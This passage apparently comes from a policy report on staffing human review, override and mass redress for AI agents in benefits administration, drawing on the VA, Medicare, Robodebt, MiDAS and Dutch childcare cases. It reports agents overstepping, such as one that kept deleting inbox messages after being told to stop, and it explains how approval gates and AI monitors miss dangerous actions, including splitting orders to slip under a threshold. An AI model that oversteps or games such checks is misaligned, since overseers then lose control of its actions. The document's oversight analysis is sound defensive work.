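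The auditors checked 160 decisions from an estimated 8,100 that the system made in the year to August 2024. Most of the grants were justified. At least 2% involved wrong payments, worth at least $2.7 million. But nearly all the decisions or letters had legal or procedural defects. Most decisions listed only the death certificate as evidence, and the notices for at least 7,000 left out findings in the family's favour, which bind anyone who later reviews the claim.

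An analyst had reported the incomplete evidence lists in April 2020, a month before the VA began to phase in the system. Staff closed the report that month without changing anything, and auditors still found similar errors in decisions from autumn 2025. The VA's quality reviewers were unlikely to catch these errors, because their checklist for automated decisions tested whether the software reached the intended result but left out most of the checks on notices and reasons that applied to human decisions. The system had also been breaking a rule that required a long explanation of each decision, and the VA resolved that problem by removing the rule. It accepted the auditors' recommendation to improve the checklist, but accepted the other two only in part or in principle.

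Devlin told lawmakers that automation "will not make any decisions and will not deny a claim", according to GovCIO Media's *VA Uses Automation, AI to Process Record Benefits Claims*. For death benefits, the audit supports Devlin on denials but not on decisions. A poor letter matters much less to someone who is getting the money than to someone who has been refused, so a payment error rate of 2% would have been a misleading reason to extend such a system to refusals.

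### Medicare hearings after contractor audits

Medicare pays private firms, called recovery audit contractors, to find bills it should not have paid, and they keep a share of what they recover. After the programme went national in 2010, hospitals began to appeal against the contractors' findings in large numbers. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, found in *Medicare Fee-for-Service* (2016) that requests for a hearing before a judge rose from 41,733 in fiscal 2010 to 432,534 in 2014. The contractors' audits were a major cause of the rise, but not the only one.

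The law generally gives judges 90 days to decide a Medicare appeal. The Department of Health and Human Services reported that 884,017 appeals were waiting by the end of fiscal 2015 and that the hearing office could decide about 77,000 a year. At that rate, the last appeal would have waited more than 11 years. For a time, the office stopped assigning most new appeals from hospitals to judges and gave priority to patients. Hospitals therefore bore most of the delay, and Medicare could keep the disputed money while they waited.

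The American Hospital Association sued in 2014 to make the department meet the deadline. In December 2016 a federal judge ordered the department to clear the backlog in stages by the end of 2020. The department argued that it could comply only by paying claims without checking whether they were valid. An appeals court set the order aside in 2017 because the judge had not established that the department could comply lawfully. After Congress raised the hearing office's budget by about 70%, the judge issued a new order in November 2018 with a deadline of September 2022, which the department largely met.

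New judges were only part of the solution. In 2014 Medicare offered hospitals 68% of the disputed amount if they dropped certain appeals, which removed around 300,000 claims without anyone deciding them. It also restricted the contractors' audits of short hospital stays, which slowed the flow of new appeals. The deadline alone had achieved little, because neither the law nor the first court order provided more judges.

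### What waiting did to disability applicants

Social Security's disability hearings became overloaded after the 2008 recession, when many more people applied for benefits. By 2016 more than 1.1 million people were waiting for a hearing, and the average wait reached about 600 days in 2017. In 2007 the agency had asked each judge to decide 500 to 700 cases a year. It later limited how many cases a judge could take, after criticism that some judges approved huge numbers with little scrutiny. The limit protected quality but reduced capacity while the queue was long.

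The agency then hired more judges and support staff with extra money from Congress, and fewer people applied as the economy recovered. By September 2019 the number waiting had fallen to about 575,000.

GAO's *Social Security Disability* (2020) found that about 110,000 people died between fiscal 2008 and 2019 before receiving a final decision on their disability benefits appeal, a little over 1% of those who appealed. Between 2014 and 2019, about 48,000 filed for bankruptcy while they waited. These figures don't show that delay caused the deaths or bankruptcies, since applicants are often already seriously ill and short of money.

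*Does Delay Cause Decay?* (Autor, Maestas and colleagues, 2015) came closer to measuring the effect of delay itself. Social Security assigns applicants to examiners more or less at random, and some examiners are slower than others, so differences between their applicants' later earnings are probably due to the wait. An extra 2.1 months before the first decision reduced applicants' annual earnings by about 5% in the long run. Working during the wait can undermine a claim, and the longer applicants stay out of work, the harder it is to return.

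The study measured delay in first decisions, but appeals take far longer. Applicants whom the agency initially refused spent an average of more than 15 additional months contesting the refusal. An applicant who wins an appeal can receive back pay for those months but can't recover the job prospects lost in the meantime. An agency should count those losses as part of the harm of delay when it sets its staffing.

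### How far the cases carry over to AI agents

New laws, a recession, contractor audits and growing demand caused most of the surges in these cases, and none of the cases shows how many errors an AI agent will make. *VA Disability Benefits* (Thomas, 2026) describes an earlier surge, in 2010, when a new rule on Agent Orange, a herbicide used in the Vietnam War, left the VA with 260,000 claims to decide. An agency will face such surges whether or not it uses an agent, so its capacity plan has to allow for them as well as the agent's mistakes.

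The cases are better evidence of what happens when first decisions are made faster than appeals can be heard. The Home Office and Medicare's contractors both increased the number of appeals without a matching increase in judges, and an AI agent could do so more suddenly.

The Medicare case also resembles a badly designed contract for an agent. The contractors earned money from the payments they challenged, while the hearing office paid to resolve the disputes. If a vendor's fee depends on how much its agent saves, and a separate tribunal hears the appeals, the vendor has little reason to avoid doubtful refusals. The operator could correct this by charging the cost of appeals to the budget that benefits from the agent.

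An operator of agents has two advantages over these agencies. It can pause the agent or reduce its volume if it has kept another way of deciding claims, whereas Social Security couldn't stop people from becoming disabled. It can also correct a shared fault in one place and reopen all the affected cases, whereas thousands of local officials may each make their own mistakes. But an operator may still fail to make the correction, as the VA did when it left a known fault in the death benefit system for more than five years.

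The VA's experience with hiring is the most useful for judging whether an operator is ready. Its staff were deciding claims, not appeals, but they needed similar training. The agency expected the surge, recruited thousands of people and kept the backlog's peak to 400,000 claims, below the 600,000 it had forecast. Even so, it had years of delays, and its accuracy fell while the recruits were learning. An operator that hires its reviewers in the month of the launch would have enough of them, but they would probably make too many mistakes.

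These backlogs are also a biased sample. Auditors and courts studied them because they had become severe, while an appeals office that keeps up with its work attracts little attention. The backlogs can show how a shortage develops and its consequences, but not how often agencies that speed up their decisions develop one.

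## Stopping an agent's action in time

The appeals in the last section took weeks or months. An agent can do serious damage in minutes, so an operator also needs people who can override it quickly. Cases wait in a queue for these people, as they do for appeal reviewers, but the time limit is much tighter because a correct override does little good if it comes too late.

### Before, during or after the action

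A person can override an agent at three points. Approval holds an action until somebody agrees to it, interruption stops an action that has begun, and reversal undoes one that has just finished. *SARC* (Besanson, 2026) proposes agent software with a gate before the action, a monitor during it and an auditor after it, each of which can pass a case to a person. The auditor examines an action too late to prevent it but can prevent the next one.

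Approval suits rare actions that nobody can undo, such as deleting the only copy of a claimant's evidence. Approval is the only control classified in *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) that pauses the agent until a person decides. Some products also let the person edit the action. Besanson's design sends an edited action back through the gate because the edit might break another rule.

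Interruption suits actions that take time or come in batches. If the invented benefits agency sends its 6,000 refusals over a working week, a supervisor who spots a fault on Monday can stop most of the wrong letters. But the stop has to work from outside the agent. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, describes how a safety researcher told an agent to confirm before acting. The agent began deleting messages from her inbox anyway and continued after she told it to stop. Cutting off its access to the mailbox would have been more reliable than another instruction. If an agent has started other agents, the stop must reach those too. Reid and colleagues recommend a shutdown signal that passes down the chain, with time limits that end any agent the signal misses.

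Reversal suits frequent actions that are easy to undo, such as moving an appointment. It causes no delay, but somebody has to notice the mistake first.

### The reversibility window

The reversibility window is the time in which a person can still undo an action without added harm. If an agent cuts a benefit on Monday and the next payment is due on Friday, the window is about four days. It may be minutes for a bank transfer and close to zero for a public post.

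Besanson compares the window with the average time that an escalated case waits for a reviewer. If the wait is longer than the window, human review is too slow for that action. The operator then has to add staff, escalate fewer cases, block that kind of action, or deny by default any action that nobody reviews in time. Besanson calls escalating fewer cases "tightening" the escalation rule, which is confusing because elsewhere in the paper a tighter rule sends reviewers more cases and lengthens the wait.

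The paper gives the example of an agent that buys supplies for a company. When the agent tries to issue a purchase order for €50,000 or more, the gate holds the order and sends it to the procurement managers, who have 600 seconds to respond. If a manager approves, the order goes out. If a manager refuses, the agent has to find another plan. If nobody answers in time, the software refuses the order. The company sets the spending threshold and time limit with its lawyers, as its way of meeting the EU AI Act's duty of human oversight. The rule applies to each order separately, so an agent could get past it by splitting a €90,000 purchase into two equal orders.

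The 600 seconds limit how long the purchase can wait. They are not strictly a reversibility window, since the order hasn't gone out and there is nothing to undo. Denial by default is fairly safe here because the agent can submit the order again. It is also safe when the benefits agent tries to stop a payment, because the claimant keeps receiving money until someone looks at the case. But if the agent tries to grant an emergency payment, the same default leaves the claimant without the money. An operator therefore has to choose the default for each kind of action according to who the delay would harm.

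### An invented override desk

Besanson calculates the wait with the Erlang C formula, which assumes that cases arrive at random and that review times vary widely:

average wait = P ÷ (c × m − a)

Here c is the number of operators, m is the number of cases each can handle in an hour, and a is the number that arrive in an hour. P is the probability that a new case finds every operator busy. To calculate it, let w = a ÷ m, the number of operators the work would keep busy on average, and let u = w ÷ c, which is utilisation. Then:

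B = (w^c ÷ c!) ÷ (1 − u)

P = B ÷ (1 + w + w²/2! + … + w^(c−1)/(c−1)! + B)

Suppose an override desk has three operators who each handle 6 escalations an hour, and 15 escalations arrive each hour. Then w is 2.5 and u is 83%. B is 15.625 and the other terms total 6.625, so P = 15.625 ÷ 22.25, or 70%. The desk can handle 18 escalations an hour, 3 more than arrive, so the average wait is 0.70 ÷ 3 = 0.234 hours, or about 14 minutes.

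| Operators | Escalations an hour | Utilisation | Average wait | Decided within 10 minutes of arriving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 15 | 83% | 14 minutes | 30% |
| 3 | 17 | 94% | 54 minutes | 12% |
| 4 | 15 | 63% | 2 minutes | 54% |

Two more escalations an hour almost quadruple the wait, and a fourth operator nearly removes it. At 18 escalations an hour, the backlog for three operators would grow without limit.

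If this desk handled the purchase orders, Besanson's rule would approve of the four-person version, because a two-minute wait is well inside 600 seconds. But the rule counts only the time before a review starts. The review itself takes ten minutes on average, which uses up the whole 600 seconds. Even with four operators, 46% of the orders would run out of time and the software would refuse them. (The calculation ignores the small relief from orders that leave the queue when they expire.)

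A test of whether an operator can stop an agent's action in time is better if it covers every stage of the response. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) proposes measuring the time from the action to the first warning, from the warning to the review, and from the review to the fix. The operator can compare the total with the time available to stop the action, and should look at the slow cases as well as the average.

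If the company gave its managers an hour instead of ten minutes, four operators would decide more than 99% of the orders in time. If it instead cut the average review from ten minutes to three, even three operators would decide 96% of them within ten minutes. The formula does not account for anything missed in a three-minute review.

### How well people check an agent's requests

The perfect reviewers in the model by Wang and Rachev look very unrealistic in the light of recent experiments.

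The largest of these studies comes from Anthropic, which makes the coding agent Claude Code. According to *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97% of the agent's requests for permission. This doesn't prove that they are careless, because most requests are harmless. So Anthropic paid for a study in which 1,053 professional testers used the agent and, once per session, saw a request whose text had been replaced with a clearly dangerous command. The testers caught it 13.6% of the time. The rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests.

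Anthropic published these figures to justify replacing human approval with an automated check, so it had an interest in the result. The testers also worked in a test environment and had no project of their own to lose. Careful professionals might do better. But these caveats less easily explain the decline during a session, which is the most important finding for staffing.

The habit of approving everything has also caused damage outside experiments. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files. In 80 of them, users had switched on automatic approval, often to avoid hundreds of requests per session. In 31, the request showed a command but didn't make its effects clear. A reviewer who sees only an instruction to run a setup script can't know what the script will do, even with more time.

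Users also approve fewer actions individually as they gain experience with an agent. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports another Anthropic study in which new users let the agent run without approvals in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users did so more often. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* adds that experienced users interrupted the agent more when something looked unusual. They had partly replaced approval with interruption, which is sensible if they are watching and any harm develops slowly. But *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, warns that repeated approval may come from fatigue and delivery pressure rather than growing trust. An operator therefore shouldn't treat a high approval rate as evidence that its staff have found the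 agent reliable.

Fewer requests don't necessarily lead to better decisions. In Yan's experiment, 113 people with no software background supervised an imaginary assistant through a day of 18 actions. Seven actions went beyond what the user had asked for, such as buying a $25 lounge pass or reading private messages.

| How the group controlled the assistant | Average requests per person | Share of excessive actions approved when asked |
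|---|---|---|
| Decided on every action | 18.0 | 40% |
| A model allowed some actions and passed on the rest | 10.0 | 46% |
| Set rules in advance: allow, ask or never | 10.9 | 67% |

The people who set rules chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which put off the decision, and then approved most of the requests they saw. They felt about as much in control as the other groups did. Yan added participants to this group after random assignment ended, and people saw a request only if their own rule called for one, so the 67% is not a clean comparison. Still, the experiment gives little support to the idea that reducing the number of requests is enough.

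In Yan's study, the people who decided on every action refused 60% of the excessive ones, while Anthropic's testers caught 14% of the dangerous commands. The tasks differed in many ways. For example, Yan's used plain-language requests and much shorter sessions. An operator can't rely on either study's catch rate and has to measure its own.

Reviewers also do worse when errors are rare, so a more accurate agent can make its reviewers less accurate. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026) reports a field experiment in which people labelling data missed a larger share of targets when targets were rarer. In one condition where 10% of the items were targets, they missed more than half, which explains why combining the judgements of more people did not help. If three people each miss 55% of errors independently and the majority decides, the group misses 57%.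 If one objection is enough to stop an action, the group misses only 17% but raises more false alarms.

Sending more cases to people may then reduce safety. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, simulated a reviewer who makes no mistakes for 25 cases and then loses two percentage points of reliability with each further case, down to a minimum of 20%. In the simulation, 42% of dangerous actions got through when the software escalated 64% of all actions, and 57% got through when it escalated everything. This result follows from the assumed fatigue, and Turan did not test it on people. Its direction matches the decline among Anthropic's testers and Bartolucci and Vivo's prediction that overloaded reviewers will check fewer drafts.

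### Limiting the load and testing the reviewers

In August 2026, Reid and colleagues at Australia's Gradient Institute recommended controls for overloaded reviewers. The main control is a maximum load for each reviewer, set separately for each level of risk. If the work exceeds that limit, the operator must slow the agents down, pause the less important ones or add reviewers. The operator also watches several measures for signs of trouble.

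| Control | What it is for | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum load per reviewer | Preventing fatigue | No trial cited; Anthropic's testers and Turan's simulation suggest that load matters |
| Queue age | Finding decisions that will come too late | Follows from queueing theory, but doesn't measure quality |
| Dwell time, or how long a reviewer spends on a case | Finding approvals that nobody considered | No trial cited |
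| Override rate | Showing how often reviewers change an action | Ambiguous, since a low rate fits a safe agent or an inattentive reviewer |
| Known errors seeded into the stream | Measuring the share that reviewers catch | Works as a measure in experiments; no trial cited of whether routine use prevents harm |

These measures are more useful together than alone. Suppose the three-person desk receives 17 escalations an hour and the average wait is still two minutes. That wait looks excellent, but it is possible only if the operators have cut their reviews from ten minutes to about six and a half. The dwell time would show the shorter reviews, and seeded errors would show whether the operators were missing more errors as a result.

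For seeded tests, Reid and colleagues suggest using invented failures or replays of near misses, and comparing what reviewers catch under normal load with what they catch when they have plenty of time. The difference would show how much more they miss because of the workload. The four-person desk receives about 120 escalations in an eight-hour day, so seeding 2% of its cases would produce about 50 results in a month. If reviewers caught 40 of the 50, the 95% confidence interval for their true catch rate would be 67% to 89%. Fifty results are enough to judge the desk as a whole, but far too few to judge each operator.

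An operator can also make the test too easy. *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* (2026) planted eight defects in an AI's data analysis. A careful reader could find five of them from the text alone, but had to check claims against their evidence to find the other three. A benefits agency needs to plant both kinds, such as a refusal with an arithmetic mistake and one whose stated wage doesn't match the payslip. It should also plant them rarely. Otherwise the reviewers get used to finding errors, and the test overstates how many they catch on a normal day.

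Mitchell and colleagues would also rotate reviewers between tasks and exclude anyone who benefits when the agent's output is approved. In the purchasing example, the manager who needs the supplies shouldn't approve the order. Reid and colleagues add that reviewers need the power to pause the work, withdraw the agent's access or roll back what it has done. They also suggest reserving some decisions for people, so that staff keep the skills they need to check the rest.

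### Whether AI reviewers can carry the load

AI reviewers don't tire, and they answer in seconds, so an operator could use them instead of the people at the desk. In Anthropic's study, the automated check blocked 89% of the dangerous commands the testers faced. It stopped 800 commands that a person had approved, while people stopped only 6 that it had allowed. Its catch rate did not fall as sessions got longer.

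The check is another AI model that examines each risky action before it runs. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that this model sees the user's messages and the agent's commands but none of the agent's explanations, so those explanations can't persuade it to make a bad decision. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, the software hands the decisions back to the user. In an earlier test, the model wrongly blocked only 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions, but it missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had overstepped. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the model identified the danger but treated something the user had said as permission. For example, a user who asks an agent to "clean up" some work has not agreed to let it overwrite the project's history.

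The check's accuracy depends heavily on the test, as it does for people. Machine Heart's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* reported that the check missed 81% of the dangerous actions in an outside test of 128 deliberately ambiguous scenarios. Many of those actions were file edits that never reached the model. Anthropic has since strengthened the check, and its miss rate on synthetic attacks by Apollo Research, a safety company, fell from 12% to 7%.

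Besanson objects to any check that calls another language model, because it slows the agent down and is unpredictable in the same way as the system it is supposed to control. Besanson prefers fixed rules, such as the €50,000 threshold. Fixed rules are more dependable where they apply, but no simple rule can determine whether a vague request authorised a particular deletion.

A more serious problem is that the reviewer may make the same mistakes as the agent. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models' errors overlap, especially among accurate models and models from the same developer. Suppose the benefits agent wrongly refuses 300 people a week and an AI reviewer catches 89% of errors, as in Anthropic's test. If the reviewer's mistakes are unrelated to the agent's, it misses 33 wrong refusals. If half of the agent's errors come from a misunderstanding that the reviewer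 shares, and it misses all of those but still catches 89% of the rest, it misses about 167. Testing the reviewer on errors that people invented would not show which of these cases applies.

Having a different model review the work helps somewhat. Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, planted 150 errors in code and documents that one model had written. Two reviews by that same model found 42.7% of them, while one review by it and one by a different model found 56.7%. The mixed pair did not clearly beat two reviews by the strongest outside model, so the gain may come from the second model being more capable, rather than from it being different. Song also could not verify some of the records from the same-model reviews. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers. The best AI system found 71, and all the systems together found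 93. In the seven that they all missed, Litvak had removed information instead of inserting a mistake.

People also have some difficulty spotting omissions. When experts checked an AI's assessments of teaching videos in *EduPanel* (2026), they caught 51% of the planted false positives but only 40% of the false negatives. In a benefits office, an agent might refuse a claim after failing to retrieve a payslip. A human or AI reviewer who read only the agent's file would find nothing wrong with the refusal.

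The reviewer therefore needs its own evidence. *Correlated Failures of AI Approval Monitors* (Zanolini, 2026) found that AI monitors reading the same forged document fail together, and recommends counting independent sources instead of votes. The benefits agency would get more from one reviewer that checks the employer's tax filing than from three that reread the claimant's payslip.

The case for AI review is strong for frequent, routine actions, because the realistic alternative is often a person who approves by reflex. It is much weaker for rare actions that nobody can undo. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems. If AI reviewers handle the routine actions, a small team of people can spend the ten minutes needed on each rare, irreversible one.

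Whoever does the reviewing, the operator has to plant errors throughout the agent's output, including in actions that never reach a person. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* proposes this test and would measure the share of planted errors that get past the AI monitors and human reviewers combined. It also puts the share of agent activity that reaches dedicated human safety review at less than 0.01%, so testing only the human reviewers would leave almost all of that activity unexamined.

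## Repairing wrong decisions in large numbers

Some wrong actions will get past every reviewer. A successful appeal changes the decision, but the effects may already have spread. Suppose the invented benefits agency wrongly cuts off a claimant for ten weeks and falsely records that she hid income. She falls behind on rent and takes out a loan. Winning the appeal restarts her payments, but she is still owed ten weeks of benefits and the cost of the loan. The false entry also remains in her file, and in the housing office's records if the agent sent its finding there.

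The repayment can also do harm if it arrives as a lump sum, because the agent may count it as savings and cut her off again. The Dutch government faced this problem when it compensated parents it had wrongly denied childcare benefits. It agreed with its tax authority that the compensation would not count as taxable wealth. But about 1,700 of the parents it supports live abroad, and the Ministerie van Financiën's *Brief van de staatssecretaris van Financiën* (2026), a letter to parliament, concedes that similar agreements with their countries are not feasible. Some of these parents could lose local benefits because of the compensation.

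### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran from 2015 to 2019, looked for overpaid welfare recipients by taking each person's yearly income from the tax office and spreading it evenly over the year's 26 fortnights. Suppose someone earned A$26,000 between July, when Australia's tax year begins, and December, then lost her job and correctly claimed benefits from January with no income. Averaging gives her A$1,000 a fortnight all year, so she seems to have hidden A$13,000 while on benefits.

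*Accountability and justice*, which called for a royal commission, estimates that the Australian government raised A$1.73 billion in illegitimate debts against about 433,000 people. The government pursued about 381,000 of them, often through private debt collectors, for almost A$752 million, or about A$2,000 each. The Prime Minister of Australia's *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* puts the number of victims at more than 500,000.

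The fault could be discovered without an audit because people could see that their debts were wrong. According to *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024), a summary by Australia's banking regulator, APRA, the scheme faced heavy public criticism by the end of 2016. The government still kept raising debts solely by averaging until November 2019. The New Daily (2023) reported evidence to the royal commission that officials had ignored serious questions and advice about whether the scheme was legal. The Federal Court ruled the scheme unlawful in 2019, and the government agreed to a A$1.2 billion settlement the next year.

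A further settlement has since brought the total redress to about A$2.4 billion, according to The Independent. Almost three-quarters of that, A$1.76 billion, is debt that the government cancelled or refunded, so most of the redress only reversed the original demands. The Independent also links the scheme to multiple suicides, which redress can't reverse. By April 2026, the investigations into politicians and officials that the royal commission had recommended were complete, and the government had published the sealed chapter that called for them (Canberra Daily's *Revealed*).

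### MiDAS

Between 2013 and 2015, a computer system called MiDAS automatically accused tens of thousands of people in Michigan of taking unemployment benefits they weren't entitled to. Bridge Michigan reports that the state later admitted that no person had checked the system's conclusions. The state had also imposed large fines and penalties automatically. Claimants sued in 2015. According to the Michigan Attorney General's settlement announcement (2022), they alleged that the state had seized their property without due process.

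The state argued for years that it didn't owe the plaintiffs compensation. It lost in the Michigan Supreme Court in July 2022 and agreed in October to pay $20 million. A judge gave final approval in January 2024, more than eight years after the lawsuit began. Carr (2024), in *Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's Faulty Automated System Finally Settled*, reports about 3,000 plaintiffs, so the settlement averages roughly $6,700 each before lawyers' fees.

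The settlement left out many of the people MiDAS had accused. Michigan Public (2022) reported that it covered only those from whom the state first took money after a certain date. The class action ended when the settlement was approved in 2024, so anyone it excluded still had to rely on another remedy in 2026.

### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

The Dutch tax authority stopped parents' childcare benefits, or demanded the money back, in ways the government now accepts were biased. Officials sometimes stopped the benefit without looking at the individual family. In other cases they refused or reduced it over the slightest irregularity, or noticed a document was missing and didn't ask for it. Lawyers, journalists and members of parliament exposed these practices over several years, and a parliamentary inquiry in December 2020 called the result an unprecedented injustice.

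About 69,600 parents applied to the recovery operation, which had recognised 43,753 of them as victims by the end of 2025, according to the Ministerie van Financiën's progress report, *Voortgangsrapportage hersteloperatie toeslagen* (2026). Parents get back the money they lost, plus 25% of that amount for material damage and €500 for every half-year between the first bad news about their benefit and the decision on their compensation. Anyone who would get less than €30,000 in total gets €30,000. Each extra year of delay therefore costs the government €1,000 per parent, except for the roughly 60% of parents who are not already above the minimum.

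The operation had cost €6.9 billion by the end of 2025, or about €158,000 per recognised parent. The main compensation accounted for only €1.7 billion of that and averaged about €40,400. The rest reflects how far the harm had spread. The government cancelled €1.06 billion in debts to public bodies, and a separate office repaid private debts for 15,502 parents, at an average of €13,921 each. Other schemes cover children, former partners and surviving relatives, and local authorities help with needs such as housing and mental health.

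Some of the third parties have only recently established their claims. On 25 November 2026, a court in The Hague published a ruling that the state was liable for harm to the children of one affected parent. Eight days later, Van Dijk, Ergin and Mathlouti asked the government about the ruling in parliament (*Een uitspraak van de Rechtbank Den Haag*, 2026). If other children also win their claims, a repair operation that was supposed to finish in 2027 will have a new group of claimants.

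### The recovery operation as a queue

The Dutch operation began with a quick test so that it could pay clear cases early. The test missed 14,805 parents whom the full assessment later accepted, about a third of all recognised victims. The full assessment has far fewer known mistakes of this kind. By March 2026, 92 of the parents it rejected had won recognition through an objection, though thousands of objections were still open.

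The full assessments took until the end of 2025. The operation had 420 full-time staff in January 2021 and did not reach its peak of 2,320 until January 2025. Meanwhile, parents it had assessed filed objections, which became a second queue. In 2024 the operation received 5,157 objections and closed 3,672. In 2025 it closed 5,597, an increase of 52%, but received 5,713, so the backlog still grew slightly, to 8,703.

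With a backlog of 8,703 objections and 5,597 closed a year, an objection takes about 19 months on average, by Little's law. The legal limit is usually 12 weeks, which the operation can extend by six. Of the objections that ended in a formal decision, 37% succeeded at least in part, so many of these parents had good reason to object. Despite the backlog, the operation had cut its staff to 1,562 by January 2026 because the assessments were almost finished.

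Parents could ask a court to order a decision by a certain date, with penalty payments if the government missed it. The Tweede Kamer's *Lijst van vragen en antwoorden* (2026), which contains the government's answers to the Dutch lower house, reports 17,937 such orders. The operation missed the deadline in 14,083 of them (79%). In June 2026 the country's highest administrative court concluded that the penalties no longer worked as an incentive. As in the Medicare case, the court deadlines did not provide staff to do the work.

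The third queue is for parents whose losses exceed the standard compensation, for example because they lost a business. Around 9,000 of them were waiting for a committee that calculates actual damages. The government estimated that the committee would need another ten to twenty years, which implies a rate of only 450 to 900 cases a year. The government therefore redirected parents to two faster routes that mostly use fixed amounts for each kind of harm: MijnHerstel, a government website, and SGH, a foundation that listens to each parent's story and then calculates the damage.

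The government had hoped that more parents would choose the website, where an offer can come after only a month, over SGH, which takes three times as long. But four in five chose SGH, according to Dagblad010's *Vertraging dreigt bij toeslagenherstel, Palmen grijpt weer in* (2026). In September SGH was finishing about 300 cases a month and needed to finish at least 675 to meet the government's target of making every parent an offer by the end of 2027. At 300 a month, it would finish about 5,800 fewer cases by then than the target requires. Moinat (2026), in *De opnieuw opgelopen vertraging bij de hersteloperatie toeslagen*, cited a newspaper report that parents were waiting 180 days before SGH started on their claims.

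People harmed by a bureaucracy may well want a person to hear them out, even if a website is quicker. An operator that plans to repair its agent's mistakes through an online form should allow for this. It should also settle on a repair method early. In a letter of March 2026, published by 1848.nl, the government acknowledged that repeated changes to the damages schemes had led some parents to wait in case a better one came along.

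In October 2026 the government expected to miss its target. Dagblad010's *Geïrriteerde Kamer wil concrete actie sneller toeslagenherstel* (2026) reported that each year of delay would cost about €200 million.

### One appeal at a time or the whole group

Australia could cancel Robodebt's debts as a group because the fault was in the method. A debt based only on averaging income had no lawful basis, so nobody had to work out what each person had actually earned. Some of those people may have been overpaid, and the government gave up the chance to find out. The Dutch government had a harder problem because officials had treated parents wrongly in several ways over many years. It decided that it could not tell who was a victim without hearing each parent's account.

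A fault in an AI agent will often be closer to Robodebt. In the invented benefits agency, a new payslip format made the agent wrongly refuse an extra 1,000 people a week. If nobody notices for three weeks, there are 3,000 wrong refusals with the same cause. If the agency relies on appeals to correct them and 40% of the claimants contest, reviewers will spend 3,000 hours finding the same fault in 1,200 cases, at 2.5 hours per case. The other 1,800 wrong refusals will remain uncorrected.

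Now suppose the agency searches for every refusal that relied on the new format and finds 5,000, of which 2,000 were correct. It fixes the fault and recalculates them all. The new calculation settles 4,500 cases, and reviewers decide the 500 unclear ones. They also check a random sample of 200 automatic results. This takes 1,750 hours, a little over half as long as the appeals, and it reaches all 3,000 people who were wrongly refused, whether or not they complained.

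Correcting decisions as a group is risky because the recalculation is another automated decision about thousands of people and may contain another fault. To limit the damage, the agency can let the software restore payments without further approval but require a person to confirm any result that leaves a claimant worse off than before. The agency also shouldn't close appeals that raise other issues. For example, a claimant whose payslip the agent misread may also dispute the household size on her record.

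Critics also object that group correction pays people who are owed nothing. The Dutch newspaper NRC reported in June 2026 that at least 20,000 parents had wrongly received compensation. Much of the dispute concerns parents who lost their benefit for supposedly not answering letters that the authority could not prove it had sent. Mailing records found later may show that it did send them. The government rejects the newspaper's conclusion because a record that a standard letter went out doesn't show whether or how the parent replied.

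Neither side can establish the number. The operation never recorded "no response" as a separate reason for recognising somebody, so the government says it would have to reassess every parent to find out. It has refused, partly because it promised that recognised parents would not have to pay the money back. The refusal seems right for people who have already waited years, but it means taxpayers bear the cost of the missing records.

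### The records that group correction needs

An ordinary case file helps a reviewer to answer "why did this person get this result?" Group correction needs the answer to the opposite question, "who else got a result for this reason?" The operator can answer it only if it can search all its decisions by cause. For each decision, it should store at least:

- the version of the model, instructions and rules that the agent used
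- the data it retrieved, including the source and format
- the rule or finding that determined the result
- every payment, message and change to a record that followed, and who received it

The last item lets the operator trace the effects to third parties. Besanson proposes a related standard for agents: for any recorded action, an auditor can determine which rules applied, where the software checked them, what the result was and how the software responded. If one agent passes work to others, the record also has to link each action to the agent that requested it. Without that link, the operator might correct the refusal but miss the debt notice that a second agent sent because of it.

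Wrong decisions are harder to find when they come from an AI model than from ordinary software, because a faulty line of code affects every case it applies to, while a model may misread some payslips in the new format and read others correctly. The operator should therefore find and recheck every case the fault could have affected, not just the ones it already knows are wrong.

Retrieving and preparing the files also takes capacity. The Dutch operation has to remove other people's details from a file before giving it to a parent, and some files run to more than a thousand pages. This took an average of 91 days per file in 2025, mainly because requests had piled up. The average fell to 45 days in early 2026.

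### Undoing an agent's actions

Software engineers have three main ways to undo what a program has done, and an agent can use all of them.

A snapshot is a copy of the data made before the agent acts. If the agent damages a folder, the operator restores the copy. This is simple and works even if nobody knows exactly what the agent changed. But restoring a copy also erases every good change made since, so a benefits agency can't restore its whole database to Monday's version because of one mistake it found on Friday.

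A transaction log records each change separately, with the old and new values, so the operator can go through the log backwards and reverse only the agent's wrong changes. Before restoring an old value, the software has to check whether somebody has changed the entry since the agent did. If a caseworker has already corrected a claimant's wage by hand, restoring the value from before the agent's change could introduce a new mistake.

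Compensating actions are for effects outside the operator's own data. Hector Garcia-Molina and Kenneth Salem set out the idea in 1987 for long database tasks, which they called sagas. Each step in a saga is paired with an action that makes up for it. If the fourth step fails, the software runs the compensating actions for the third, second and first steps, in that order. These actions don't restore the earlier state exactly. A refund, for example, leaves both the charge and the refund on the customer's statement.

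For the claimant at the start of this section, the pairs might be:

| Agent's step | Compensating action | What may remain |
|---|---|---|
| Changes the wage on her file | Restore the correct wage | Decisions that other offices based on the wrong one |
| Stops her weekly payment | Restart it and pay the missed weeks | Late rent and the cost of a loan |
| Sends her a refusal letter | Send a correction | She has read the letter and may have acted on it |
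| Reports her to the housing office | Withdraw the report and ask for a new decision | Another family has the flat |

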